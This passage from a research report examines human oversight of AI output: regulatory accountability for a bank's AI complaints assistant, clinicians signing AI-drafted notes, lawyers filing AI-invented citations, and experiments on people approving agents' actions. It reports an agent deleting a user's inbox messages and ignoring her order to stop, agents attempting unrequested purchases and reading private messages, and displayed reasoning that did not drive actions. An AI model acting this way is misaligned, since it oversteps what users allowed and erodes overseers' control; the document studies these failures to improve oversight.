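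The FCA expects firms to understand where an AI model's training data came from, according to WilmerHale. A bank that rents a general-purpose LLM can rarely trace all of that data, so it can't fully meet this expectation. After discussions with around 140 firms in 2025, the FCA reported that firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The FCA did not add any requirements.

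The closest precedent is a failed computer migration at the UK bank TSB, which did not involve AI. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform that a technology company owned by its Spanish parent had built and would run, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and in 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under the conduct rules. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

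The Abarca case suggests that a manager can't rely on a vendor's assurances, but that the regulator doesn't expect them to do the vendor's job. The chief operating officer could insist on notice before each update, keep the old version until the bank has tested the new one, and stop automatic refunds if the vendor refuses. The officer can stop the refunds even if the bank can't inspect the model, but this is harder if the bank has let its manual process lapse, which is a good reason to take the FCA's warning about overreliance seriously.

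Measuring how many errors reviewers miss can also create evidence against the manager responsible. If internal audit had never planted the 40 errors, the chief operating officer could have said in October that nobody knew the officers were missing so much. To fine the chief operating officer, the FCA would then have to show that a competent manager would have commissioned such a test. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a recruitment firm's guide from July 2026, noted that no enforcement case had yet set a precedent for AI. It suggested that reasonable steps plausibly include human review and evidence of who owns and approved each process, which the bank could produce without counting missed errors. A cautious manager might therefore prefer keeping an approval log to testing the reviewers. The FCA could remove this incentive by stating that it will treat failure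 to measure as a failure to take reasonable steps.

### The disputed gap and the case against new rules

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, criticised the October publication a month after it appeared. He argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (Rundle, 2026) that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability and that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects. The criticism has some force because the Treasury Committee had asked specifically about the assurance expected of senior managers. The chief operating officer needs to know whether catching 33 errors out of 40 is good enough, and can't learn that from a recommendation to have clear governance.

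On 24 November, six days after Rundle's article, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations about agents for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. That audience is sensible because vendors can affect so much of the refund process, but the expectations don't bring vendors' executives into the senior managers regime.

The FCA had meanwhile commissioned the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI might change retail financial services by 2030. The FCA published it in July 2026, after MPs had criticised the regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). Manchanda and Lovegrove, in *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, describe the review's five-step scale of autonomy, which starts with a person operating AI as a tool and moves on to a person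 collaborating with it. When the complaints assistant pays a £40 refund that nobody has seen, it is well past both steps.

According to HSF Kramer, another law firm, the review calls the UK's existing framework a "credible foundation for an AI-enabled financial system" but warns that mismatches could emerge as AI becomes more autonomous. The review places the most significant change at the level of the whole system, where many firms depend on the same AI. A senior manager at one bank can do little about this shared dependence. If ten banks rent one model and an update makes it ignore payment instructions, ten chief operating officers may each have taken reasonable steps while customers of all ten banks lose money.

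A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports seven recommendations. The senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty stay as they are, though the law firm expects clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. Within three to six months, the FCA is to review which activities it regulates. By 19 October, the FCA was incorporating six of the recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

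The FCA argues that it does not need to write AI rules because its requirements concern outcomes and so already cover AI, and that detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (BCLP, 2025), in its account of the FCA's evidence to Parliament, presents this position as a balance between promoting innovation and protecting consumers. The complaints assistant supports the FCA's case. It probably falls outside the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight, but in the UK nobody has to decide whether it is high-risk, or even whether it is AI, before asking the chief operating officer about a wrong refund. The UK regime also requires the bank to name that person, whereas under the OCC's framework a US bank merely "may" do so.

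The drawback is that managers learn the standard late, possibly from the first enforcement case. TheCityUK, an industry body, told the Mills Review that its members wanted clarity about how the regime applies when unregulated technology providers are involved. Some favoured non-binding, scenario-based examples, and others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

Examples of this kind seem the better option because they would narrow the gap without a new rule. The FCA could publish an invented case like the misdirected refund, including the caseloads, test results and minutes, and explain at which point it would consider the manager's steps unreasonable. Firms could disagree with its reasoning, and the FCA could replace the case when agents change. The chief operating officer would also learn from the case whether the FCA expects a test with planted errors.

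Even a diligent chief operating officer who answers for the process will read almost none of the 2,000 letters it produces each day. By contrast, a doctor who signs a clinical note drafted by a model, or a lawyer who signs a court filing, answers for that document and is supposed to have read it.

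## Clinicians and lawyers who sign documents drafted by a model

When a doctor signs a clinical note drafted by software, the same person reviews the output, validates it and becomes accountable for it. Licensed professions used this arrangement long before language models. Consultants sign letters that secretaries typed, and partners sign court filings that trainees wrote. Signers who are careless enough can lose their licence, so they have a stronger reason to read the document than the hypothetical bank's complaints officer.

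### What health services ask of the signer

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, now usually with an LLM. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the patient's record. The user must check the notes every time, soon enough for the check to be meaningful, and correct any inaccuracy before the note enters the record. The guidance specifies who reviews, when, and with what authority, which is more than most of the research surveyed by Chaturvedi and colleagues specifies. It doesn't say whether the user should compare the note with the transcript or rely on memory.

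NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers the employer's responsibilities. The nearest US equivalent is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The Joint Commission is the main US hospital accreditor, and CHAI brings together health systems and technology companies.

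| | NHS England | Joint Commission and CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The user approves every output before anyone acts on it | No rule that a clinician reviews each draft; staff receive training on a tool's use and limits |
| Error reporting | Local incident systems that feed a national patient safety service | Internal incident systems, plus voluntary reports to an independent body that hide the hospital's identity |
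| Monitoring | Continuing audits of notes, using data collected independently of the manufacturer | Checks scaled to risk; documentation tools "can be checked periodically" |
| Responsibility | The user answers for accuracy; the NHS trust may be liable for harm | A designated person leads the use of AI, and the hospital's board receives regular updates |

The American guidance probably underrates the risk of errors in documentation. It advises hospitals to check a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about care, and it treats note-taking as administrative. But if a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, the next doctor may rely on the note and prescribe penicillin.

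The American guidance is also voluntary. The certification that the Joint Commission launched in 2026 is voluntary too, and it covers hospitals' governance, not individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The commentary *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear in the US who should validate the models and who should pay when something goes wrong.

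### How often the drafts are wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors and proposed 5,898 that seemed important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 survived. On this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Many of the errors concerned allergies or medication, and two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The scribes had no access to patient records. The rate was 24.8% after excluding invented identities and dates, which such access might have prevented.

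Clinicians who checked samples of the surviving errors upheld 32 of 33. But one of them also judged that nine errors the models had rejected were real, so the strict count may be too low. When the team reran part of the review with a more lenient instruction, the share of proposed errors that the models accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample had an error. A hospital that compares two vendors' error rates needs to know how each vendor counted errors.

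Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, collected ratings from doctors who had been present at the visits. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real but misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error. The physicians were volunteers, and the product is now more than two years old, so current rates may well differ. Still, the omission rate is close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found.

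Notes written by people also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. They also cite a comparison of eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers, in which the AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality. Neither result supports signing a draft unread, but a draft should be judged against the note the doctor would otherwise have written, often from memory at the end of a clinic.

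### What gets past the reader

Counts of errors in drafts don't show how many remain after the physician signs. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes, of which physicians left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. Many of these were probably fine, since the physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. A low editing rate, like a low override rate, can mean either that the drafts were good or that the physician didn't read them carefully.

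In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, with errors planted in four of the replies. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error, so on average they caught about 30% of the errors. The experiment was small and simulated, and it used messages instead of consultation notes, but it tested the right task, which is a doctor reading an LLM's draft before approving it.

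Review has worked much better elsewhere. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes came from older dictation software, which tends to garble words, and professional transcriptionists edited them against the recording before the doctors signed. An LLM's errors are usually harder to see. Some are obvious, and *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic whose AI scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plant care". But the same scribe also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's note, which a tired reader could easily miss.

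In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. This is evidence that doctors check this documentation, but they can report only the errors they noticed.

Wang and colleagues had 40 clinicians look for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, with and without AI help, in a randomised crossover experiment (*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, 2023). The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI help to automation bias. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) presents this as the failure that the EU AI Act's wording on automation bias anticipates but cannot prevent.

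AI help raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, which reduces errors from 128 to 36 per 1,000 diagnoses. About 16 of those 36 errors (45.5%) involved automation bias, so the AI prevented far more errors than it caused. The AI was an imaging system that proposed a diagnosis, not an LLM that drafted text, so the 45.5% shouldn't be applied to clinical notes.

A licence and long experience only partly protect against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review describes it as plausible that an LLM's fluent prose makes automation bias more likely,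 but found no study that tested this directly.

### Looking for something that isn't there

Omissions are especially hard for a reader to catch because nothing in the draft looks wrong. Suppose a patient mentions during a consultation that her father died of a heart attack at 45, and the scribe leaves this out. The note reads well, and every sentence in it is true. An automated support score would be perfect because it covers only the claims in the note.

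Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well AI reviewers find such gaps. They took a complete note, removed or altered one fact, and checked whether the reviewer gave the damaged version a lower score. Chance would give 0.5. Across eight designs, the reviewers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Results improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

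If 180 of 1,000 notes had an omission, a check with those rates would flag about 66 of them, miss the other 114, and raise about 51 false alarms. The rates come from a purpose-built benchmark, and the team had to recalibrate the method for commercial notes, so a clinic could get quite different results.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But a physician answering a patient's message can reread it, while a doctor reviewing a note hours after the appointment may have forgotten what the patient said. In the Davis pilot, the median gap between the visit and the rating was 3.9 hours.

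A doctor who relies on an interpreter may never have known what the patient said. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a simulation in which two scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the notes, including eight and ten of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't correct these errors however carefully they read the note, though NHS England suggests additional checks by a speaker of the language if the scribe itself did the translating.

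A later check needs the recording or the transcript, and NHS England's guidance allows a clinic to delete both after the professional signs the summary. Deletion protects privacy, since patients say things in consultations that don't belong in a permanent record. It also destroys the only evidence that the father's heart attack was mentioned. The guidance permits longer retention to monitor a tool's safety and accuracy, and clinics should use this exception. A clinic with 1,000 notes a month could keep a random 50 recordings for a few weeks and have a second clinician compare them with the signed notes. At ten minutes each, the comparisons would take a little over eight hours. If omissions survived in 18% of the signed notes, the clinician would find about nine notes with omissions.

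### Invented cases in court filings

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In July 2024 the American Bar Association applied its model rules of conduct to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read all of them if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The standard for court filings is stricter. Before submission, lawyers must review the output, including its citations, and correct any errors, including omissions such as a failure to mention controlling authority.

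The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided together with another case in June 2025. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister acting for a homeless man, had cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. In the other case, a claim for £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client did with AI tools, although clients normally rely on their solicitors to check the law.

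Forey denied using AI. The court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately cited false cases, and that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings. It chose not to start them, partly because of unanswered questions about who had trained and supervised her. The court referred Forey and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators. An earlier judge had already ordered Forey and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

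Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It held about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 700 by that December. Many of the people in it represented themselves, so had no professional licence at risk. For lawyers, typical sanctions have been a warning, an order to pay the other side's costs, a referral to the regulator or, in the US, a fine of roughly $1,000 to $10,000. Some sanctions have been heavier, as in *Lacey v State Farm* (2025), where two firms had to pay about $31,000 after the official handling the dispute found the authorities they cited persuasive, looked them up and discovered that some didn't exist.

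| | Invented citation | Omission from a clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| What a checker needs | A legal database | The recording, the transcript or a good memory |
| Time to check | A few minutes for each citation | Long enough to go through the whole consultation |
| Who else is likely to look | The opposing lawyers and the judge | Perhaps the patient or a later clinician |
| When the error comes to light | Often before the court decides | Possibly never |

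Some legal errors are harder to find than invented cases. If the model misdescribes a real case, checking it takes longer because somebody has to read the case. A filing can also leave out a binding precedent that goes against the client, much as a clinical note can leave out an allergy. The opposing lawyers have every reason to find that precedent, but no opposing party searches a patient's note for gaps.

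### Whether sanctions have reduced the errors

The rise from 120 cases to more than 700 suggests that sanctions have failed. In *Johnson v Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers and disqualified them from the case.

The number of cases in the database can't show whether sanctions have worked, because it also depends on how many lawyers use AI and how closely courts check. Suppose lawyers make 10,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, 100 of which contain an invented case, and courts notice 60. The next year they make 80,000, of which 400 contain an invented case, and courts notice 360. The database would show six times as many cases even though the error rate had halved, from 1% to 0.5%. Sanctions may have lowered the error rate in this way, but showing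 it would require regularly checking a random sample of filings.

The safer conclusion is that sanctions have not stopped the errors, even though conditions for deterrence are unusually good: citations are quick to check, invented ones are likely to be discovered, and the embarrassment is public. Deterrence should be much weaker in medicine, where omissions are less likely to be discovered. If a professional expects a £2,000 penalty for nine in ten invented citations, each one carries an expected cost of £1,800. If the same penalty followed one omission in a hundred, the expected cost would be £20. Heavier penalties would do little to fix this, and they might discourage doctors from reporting errors they find in notes they have already signed.

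### Duties for employers and vendors

The signer doesn't control most of what makes a careful check possible, because employers set the number of appointments. Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a day and spends six minutes documenting each visit. If a scribe cuts that time by 30%, as the Dutch cardiologists reported for their clinic, the doctor saves 45 minutes a day. If the hospital fills those minutes with three more appointments, the doctor has no extra time to read the drafts closely. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders, lists extra appointments among the expected benefits. It asks boards to ensure training, clear accountability and attention to automation bias, but not to protect time for review.

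Employers already bear some of the legal risk. NHS England warns that liability for a wrong note may default to the trust, which can't delegate its duty of care to patients. In US federal courts, a law firm normally shares responsibility when one of its lawyers breaches the rule on signed filings. Opinion 512 requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI, and the *Ayinde* court warned heads of chambers and managing partners that it would ask whether they had taken practical measures. But in *Johnson v Dunn*, the judge spared the lawyers' firm because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misconduct, including adopting a policy on AI. That is fair to the firm, but a policy alone is a low standard if nobody checks whether lawyers follow it.

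Vendors have fewer duties. In July 2026 the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, confirmed in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that a scribe intended only to summarise a conversation for a clinician to review and edit is not a medical device, but that one that saves its notes without review and orders tests on its own is. Vendors of the first kind of scribe therefore have no duty under device law to monitor their products after sale or report serious incidents, though the NHS's clinical safety standard still applies to them. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* notes that suppliers previously had to register their scribes as low-risk devices to join the NHS registry. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics object that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

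The MHRA's position is a reasonable reading of a law whose application depends on a product's intended purpose, and full device regulation might keep useful scribes away from small practices. But the position leaves the signer relying on information that only the vendor has. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so a doctor who has learned how one model behaves may not find out that the vendor has replaced it. In its letter, NHS England tells trusts to secure contractual rights to audit suppliers and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. A large trust can negotiate those terms more easily than a practice with four doctors, which is a good argument for requiring vendors, as a condition of sale, to give notice of updates and publish an error rate, along with the method used to count errors.

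The main objection to sharing duties is that everyone may feel less responsible. A doctor may skim a note because the hospital audits notes, and the hospital may audit less because the vendor publishes a low error rate. Of the three, only the doctor was in the room with the patient. The signature requirement should therefore stay, and the employer and vendor should do only what the signer can't. The employer should provide time for review and measure missed errors, and the vendor should report changes to the model and its known faults.

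Employers could measure how often signers miss errors without putting anyone at risk. A law firm could insert an invented case into ten internal drafts a month and set its filing software to block those drafts whether or not the lawyer signs them. A hospital could use drafts from recorded mock consultations, remove an allergy from some of them, and give doctors the same few minutes to review them that they have in clinic. If most of the doctors signed without noticing, the hospital would have good reason to allow more time or change how it presents the drafts before disciplining anyone.

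## Experiments on human approval of AI agents' actions, and an incident at Anthropic

Someone overseeing an AI agent has to judge an action that is about to happen, often from a one-line request. A wrong approval may take effect within a second, whereas a lawyer who finds an invented case in a draft can delete it before the court sees it. Research on how well people judge agents' actions is recent and limited, but the best experiment so far suggests that they approve many actions they never asked for.

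### What changes when the reviewer approves actions

An agent can generate many approval requests for each piece of work. If the hypothetical bank's assistant takes six steps to make a refund and a clerk has to approve each step, the 300 daily refunds produce 1,800 requests. Approving 300 refunds at three minutes each would take 15 hours. If the clerks spent the same 15 hours on 1,800 requests, they would have thirty seconds for each.

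Each request also comes with less context. Changing a customer's payout account and refunding a disputed fee are both routine. Together they may send the customer's money to a fraudster, but a clerk who sees one step at a time is unlikely to notice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an overseer would have to follow the agent's plan, its tools, the values it passes to them and its stated reasoning, all of which appear faster than anyone can read. The overseer is often also the user, who is trying to get something else done.

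Finally, the harm may be irreversible, for example if an agent deletes a file that has no backup. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and no software enforced it.

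These problems grow when agents work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say one possible failure is that oversight becomes saturated before people can intervene.

### Three conditions for catching an error

A 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, brought together researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law to work out what effective oversight requires. In the resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that catching an AI system's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseers are capable of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work.

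A weakness in any one of these limits how many errors human review can prevent. Suppose 90% of the bank's wrong refunds look wrong on the approval screen, officers spot 80% of those, and the payment system stops 90% of the payments they reject. The bank then prevents 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the errors. Better training for officers could raise that to 81% at most.

The conditions also help locate a failure. An allergy missing from a clinical note is hard to detect if nobody kept the recording. The physicians who missed planted errors in draft messages had the errors in front of them. The researcher whose inbox was disappearing saw the problem at once but had no working way to intervene.

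Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a reviewer is not enough by itself. They also describe a more demanding goal, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. This requires overseers to accept correct outputs as well as fix wrong ones. A bank clerk who rejects every refund stops all wrong payments but fails to meet this goal, because the clerk also blocks valid refunds.

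### An experiment with three ways of giving permission

In August 2026 Yan tested how well people without a software background control an agent in everyday tasks. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The overreaching actions included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

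Yan recruited US residents online and received 121 complete submissions. Exclusion rules set in advance left 113 people, in three groups:

- **Approve everything** (34 people): the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **AI escalation** (44 people): an AI model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones.
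- **Own rules** (35 people): before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

All three groups saw the same plain description of each action, including any amount, recipient or data involved. The rules people wrote themselves did not protect them best.

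| | Approve everything | AI escalation | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when shown | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

After statistical adjustment, the own-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points), which means it let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. The gap with the AI-escalation group was 14.5 points, but it did not remain statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through, so the stricter groups were not refusing everything.

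Most participants had written rules that left the decision until the assistant asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

Some of these approvals were arguably reasonable. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 88% of the people who approved everything allowed it, probably because it seemed helpful. Excluding that call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, which is still high for actions such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting a file.

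Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A bank that asks its officers whether they feel in control of the assistant would therefore learn little about how many wrong refunds they stop.

### Why the approval rates don't show that rules caused approvals

The figures of 40.3%, 46.1% and 66.8% describe different sets of decisions, so they don't show that writing rules makes people more permissive. Everyone in the first two groups saw all seven overreaching actions, but people in the own-rules group saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. The ten participants who chose "never" for private information were not asked whether the assistant could read their messages, so their likely refusals are missing from the 66.8% figure.

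Suppose ten people face the same request and four would refuse it, so the approval rate is 60%. If three of those four had set a "never" rule beforehand, only seven people would see the request and six would approve it. The approval rate would rise to 86% without anyone changing their mind.

This selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The own-rules group faced 245 overreaching actions, 46 of which the rules settled without a prompt. Even if participants would have refused all 46, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. The groups also differed in how many requests they saw and whether they had thought about permissions beforehand. Yan treats the comparison of approval rates as exploratory and does not claim to know why the own-rules group approved more.

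The difference in blocked actions is sounder evidence because it counts all seven actions for everyone. But it is weakened because Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more for the own-rules group alone. The result was similar among the 94 participants from the random stage, where the own-rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved everything. The comparison is still between three complete designs, so it cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

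The larger uncertainty is how people would behave in real use. The participants' own money and messages were never at risk, which may have made them careless. But the session took about 11 minutes, so approval fatigue had little time to develop, and people who answer such requests all day might do worse.

### What developers do, and what companies told NIST

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. They found that oversight starts well before there is anything to approve. Developers restrict what an agent may do before giving it a task, work out a plan with it, watch it run, and review the result.

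The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for.

These interviews are good evidence of what developers do, but they don't measure how many errors developers miss. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to talk. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose experienced users at well-resourced companies and expect others to find oversight harder.

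When NIST consulted companies that sell AI agents about the security of agents, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the AI search company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. These companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but admitting the problem is also awkward for them because confirmation requests are among the safeguards they offer. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this weakness by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

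Mitchell and colleagues argue, more pessimistically, that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as a system does more by itself, its operators get less practice and are less prepared when it fails. A complaints officer who has not worked out a refund by hand for two years may no longer notice that the assistant has misread a policy. Careless approvals could also do lasting harm if developers train later models on them.

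Much of the evidence for this decline comes from other kinds of automation, and experience with agents may also have benefits. In measurements published in February 2026, Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been moving from approving actions to monitoring the agent, not just paying less attention. The interruptions don't show whether these users stopped the right actions.

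### The evidence for the proposed remedies

Approving a plan replaces many requests with one. Instead of six separate steps, the bank's officer would approve "refund the $48 fee to the customer's existing account and send a confirmation". The developers' habit of planning with agents suggests that this is workable. But Mitchell and colleagues report that some of them took the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and cite research in which the reasoning an agent displayed did not drive its actions. Neither paper measures whether people catch more errors in plans than in single steps. The bank's payment system could refuse any payment that differs from the approved one, so that the bank would not have to rely on the agent to keep to the plan.

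Yan's experiment offers some direct but mixed evidence on escalating only high-impact actions. AI escalation cut the number of requests from 18 to 10 while still showing users every overreaching action. Seven of the 10 requests were overreaching, compared with seven of 18 when every action needed approval, so each deserved more suspicion. People also spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds instead of 8, though perhaps only because the easy requests were gone. They still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. Reducing the number of requests saved time, but there is no sign that it made people more discerning.

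Escalation also worked unusually well in this experiment, where the model flagged all seven overreaching actions. In real use it will miss some. Yan separately built software that sorts an agent's tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, and simulated "never" rules on 120 tools that people had labelled. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This review could not catch mistakes the software made confidently, a problem that also appeared in Yorke's experiment on referral rules.

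In the same experiment, "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered, while participants who had chosen "ask" denied only 66 of the 199 they saw. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped every attempt to read messages or bank records without blocking anything the day's tasks required. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for this category, perhaps because they didn't know what they might need later. A single rule is harder to set for a category such as "spending money", since the day's tasks required the airport ride but not the lounge pass. The bank knows its assistant's work better than these participants knew their imaginary day, so it can write narrower rules. It could ban changes to payout accounts and let the assistant refund fees only to the account that paid them.

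Making actions reversible makes it easier to intervene, but not to detect errors. Yan suggested a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action, or a way to undo it later, but tested neither. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. The bank could hold each refund for 24 hours, but this would help only if someone noticed a mistake in that time, for example if a customer replied to the confirmation email or an officer examined the day's payments. Some actions can't be reversed, so if the bank sends a bereaved customer a mistaken letter, it can only send a correction.

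Mitchell and colleagues also ask developers to add deliberate pauses at important decisions, and deployers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep them practised in the underlying work. These measures draw on decades of research into automation, but not yet on trials with AI agents. The bank could run such a trial cheaply because it already plants errors in the officers' queue. It could compare how many of these the officers catch in the first and last hours of a shift, with and without rotation.

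### When the reviewer is an AI model

An AI reviewer doesn't tire, and it is cheap enough to check everything. In October 2026, Lijo tested one on a routine financial task (*Counting the Bandages*, 2026). A Claude model drafted short briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. In some drafts, Lijo planted one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period or another company. A second, more capable Claude model reviewed each draft and could look up the original figures line by line, with nine lookups covering the whole brief.

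The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each error that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes, and it was worth doing when the chance of an error was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. The bank used the same kind of calculation to decide which letters to refer to a clerk.

One of the main hypotheses, which Lijo fixed before the experiment, was that the reviewer would check more when told that the drafts contained more errors. It did, in effect by following the arithmetic in its instructions, but the increase was not gradual. In 96% of the reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. When the stated error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in all of them.

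The other main hypotheses concerned a reviewer that trusts the drafts too much. Lijo gave it 40 drafts and told it that 3% contained an error, when 30% did. Skipping the check looks sensible at 3%, where the expected loss is 18 minutes, but the true expected loss was 180 minutes.

| | Told the true rate, 30% | Told 3% | Told 3%, and to treat the figure as unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
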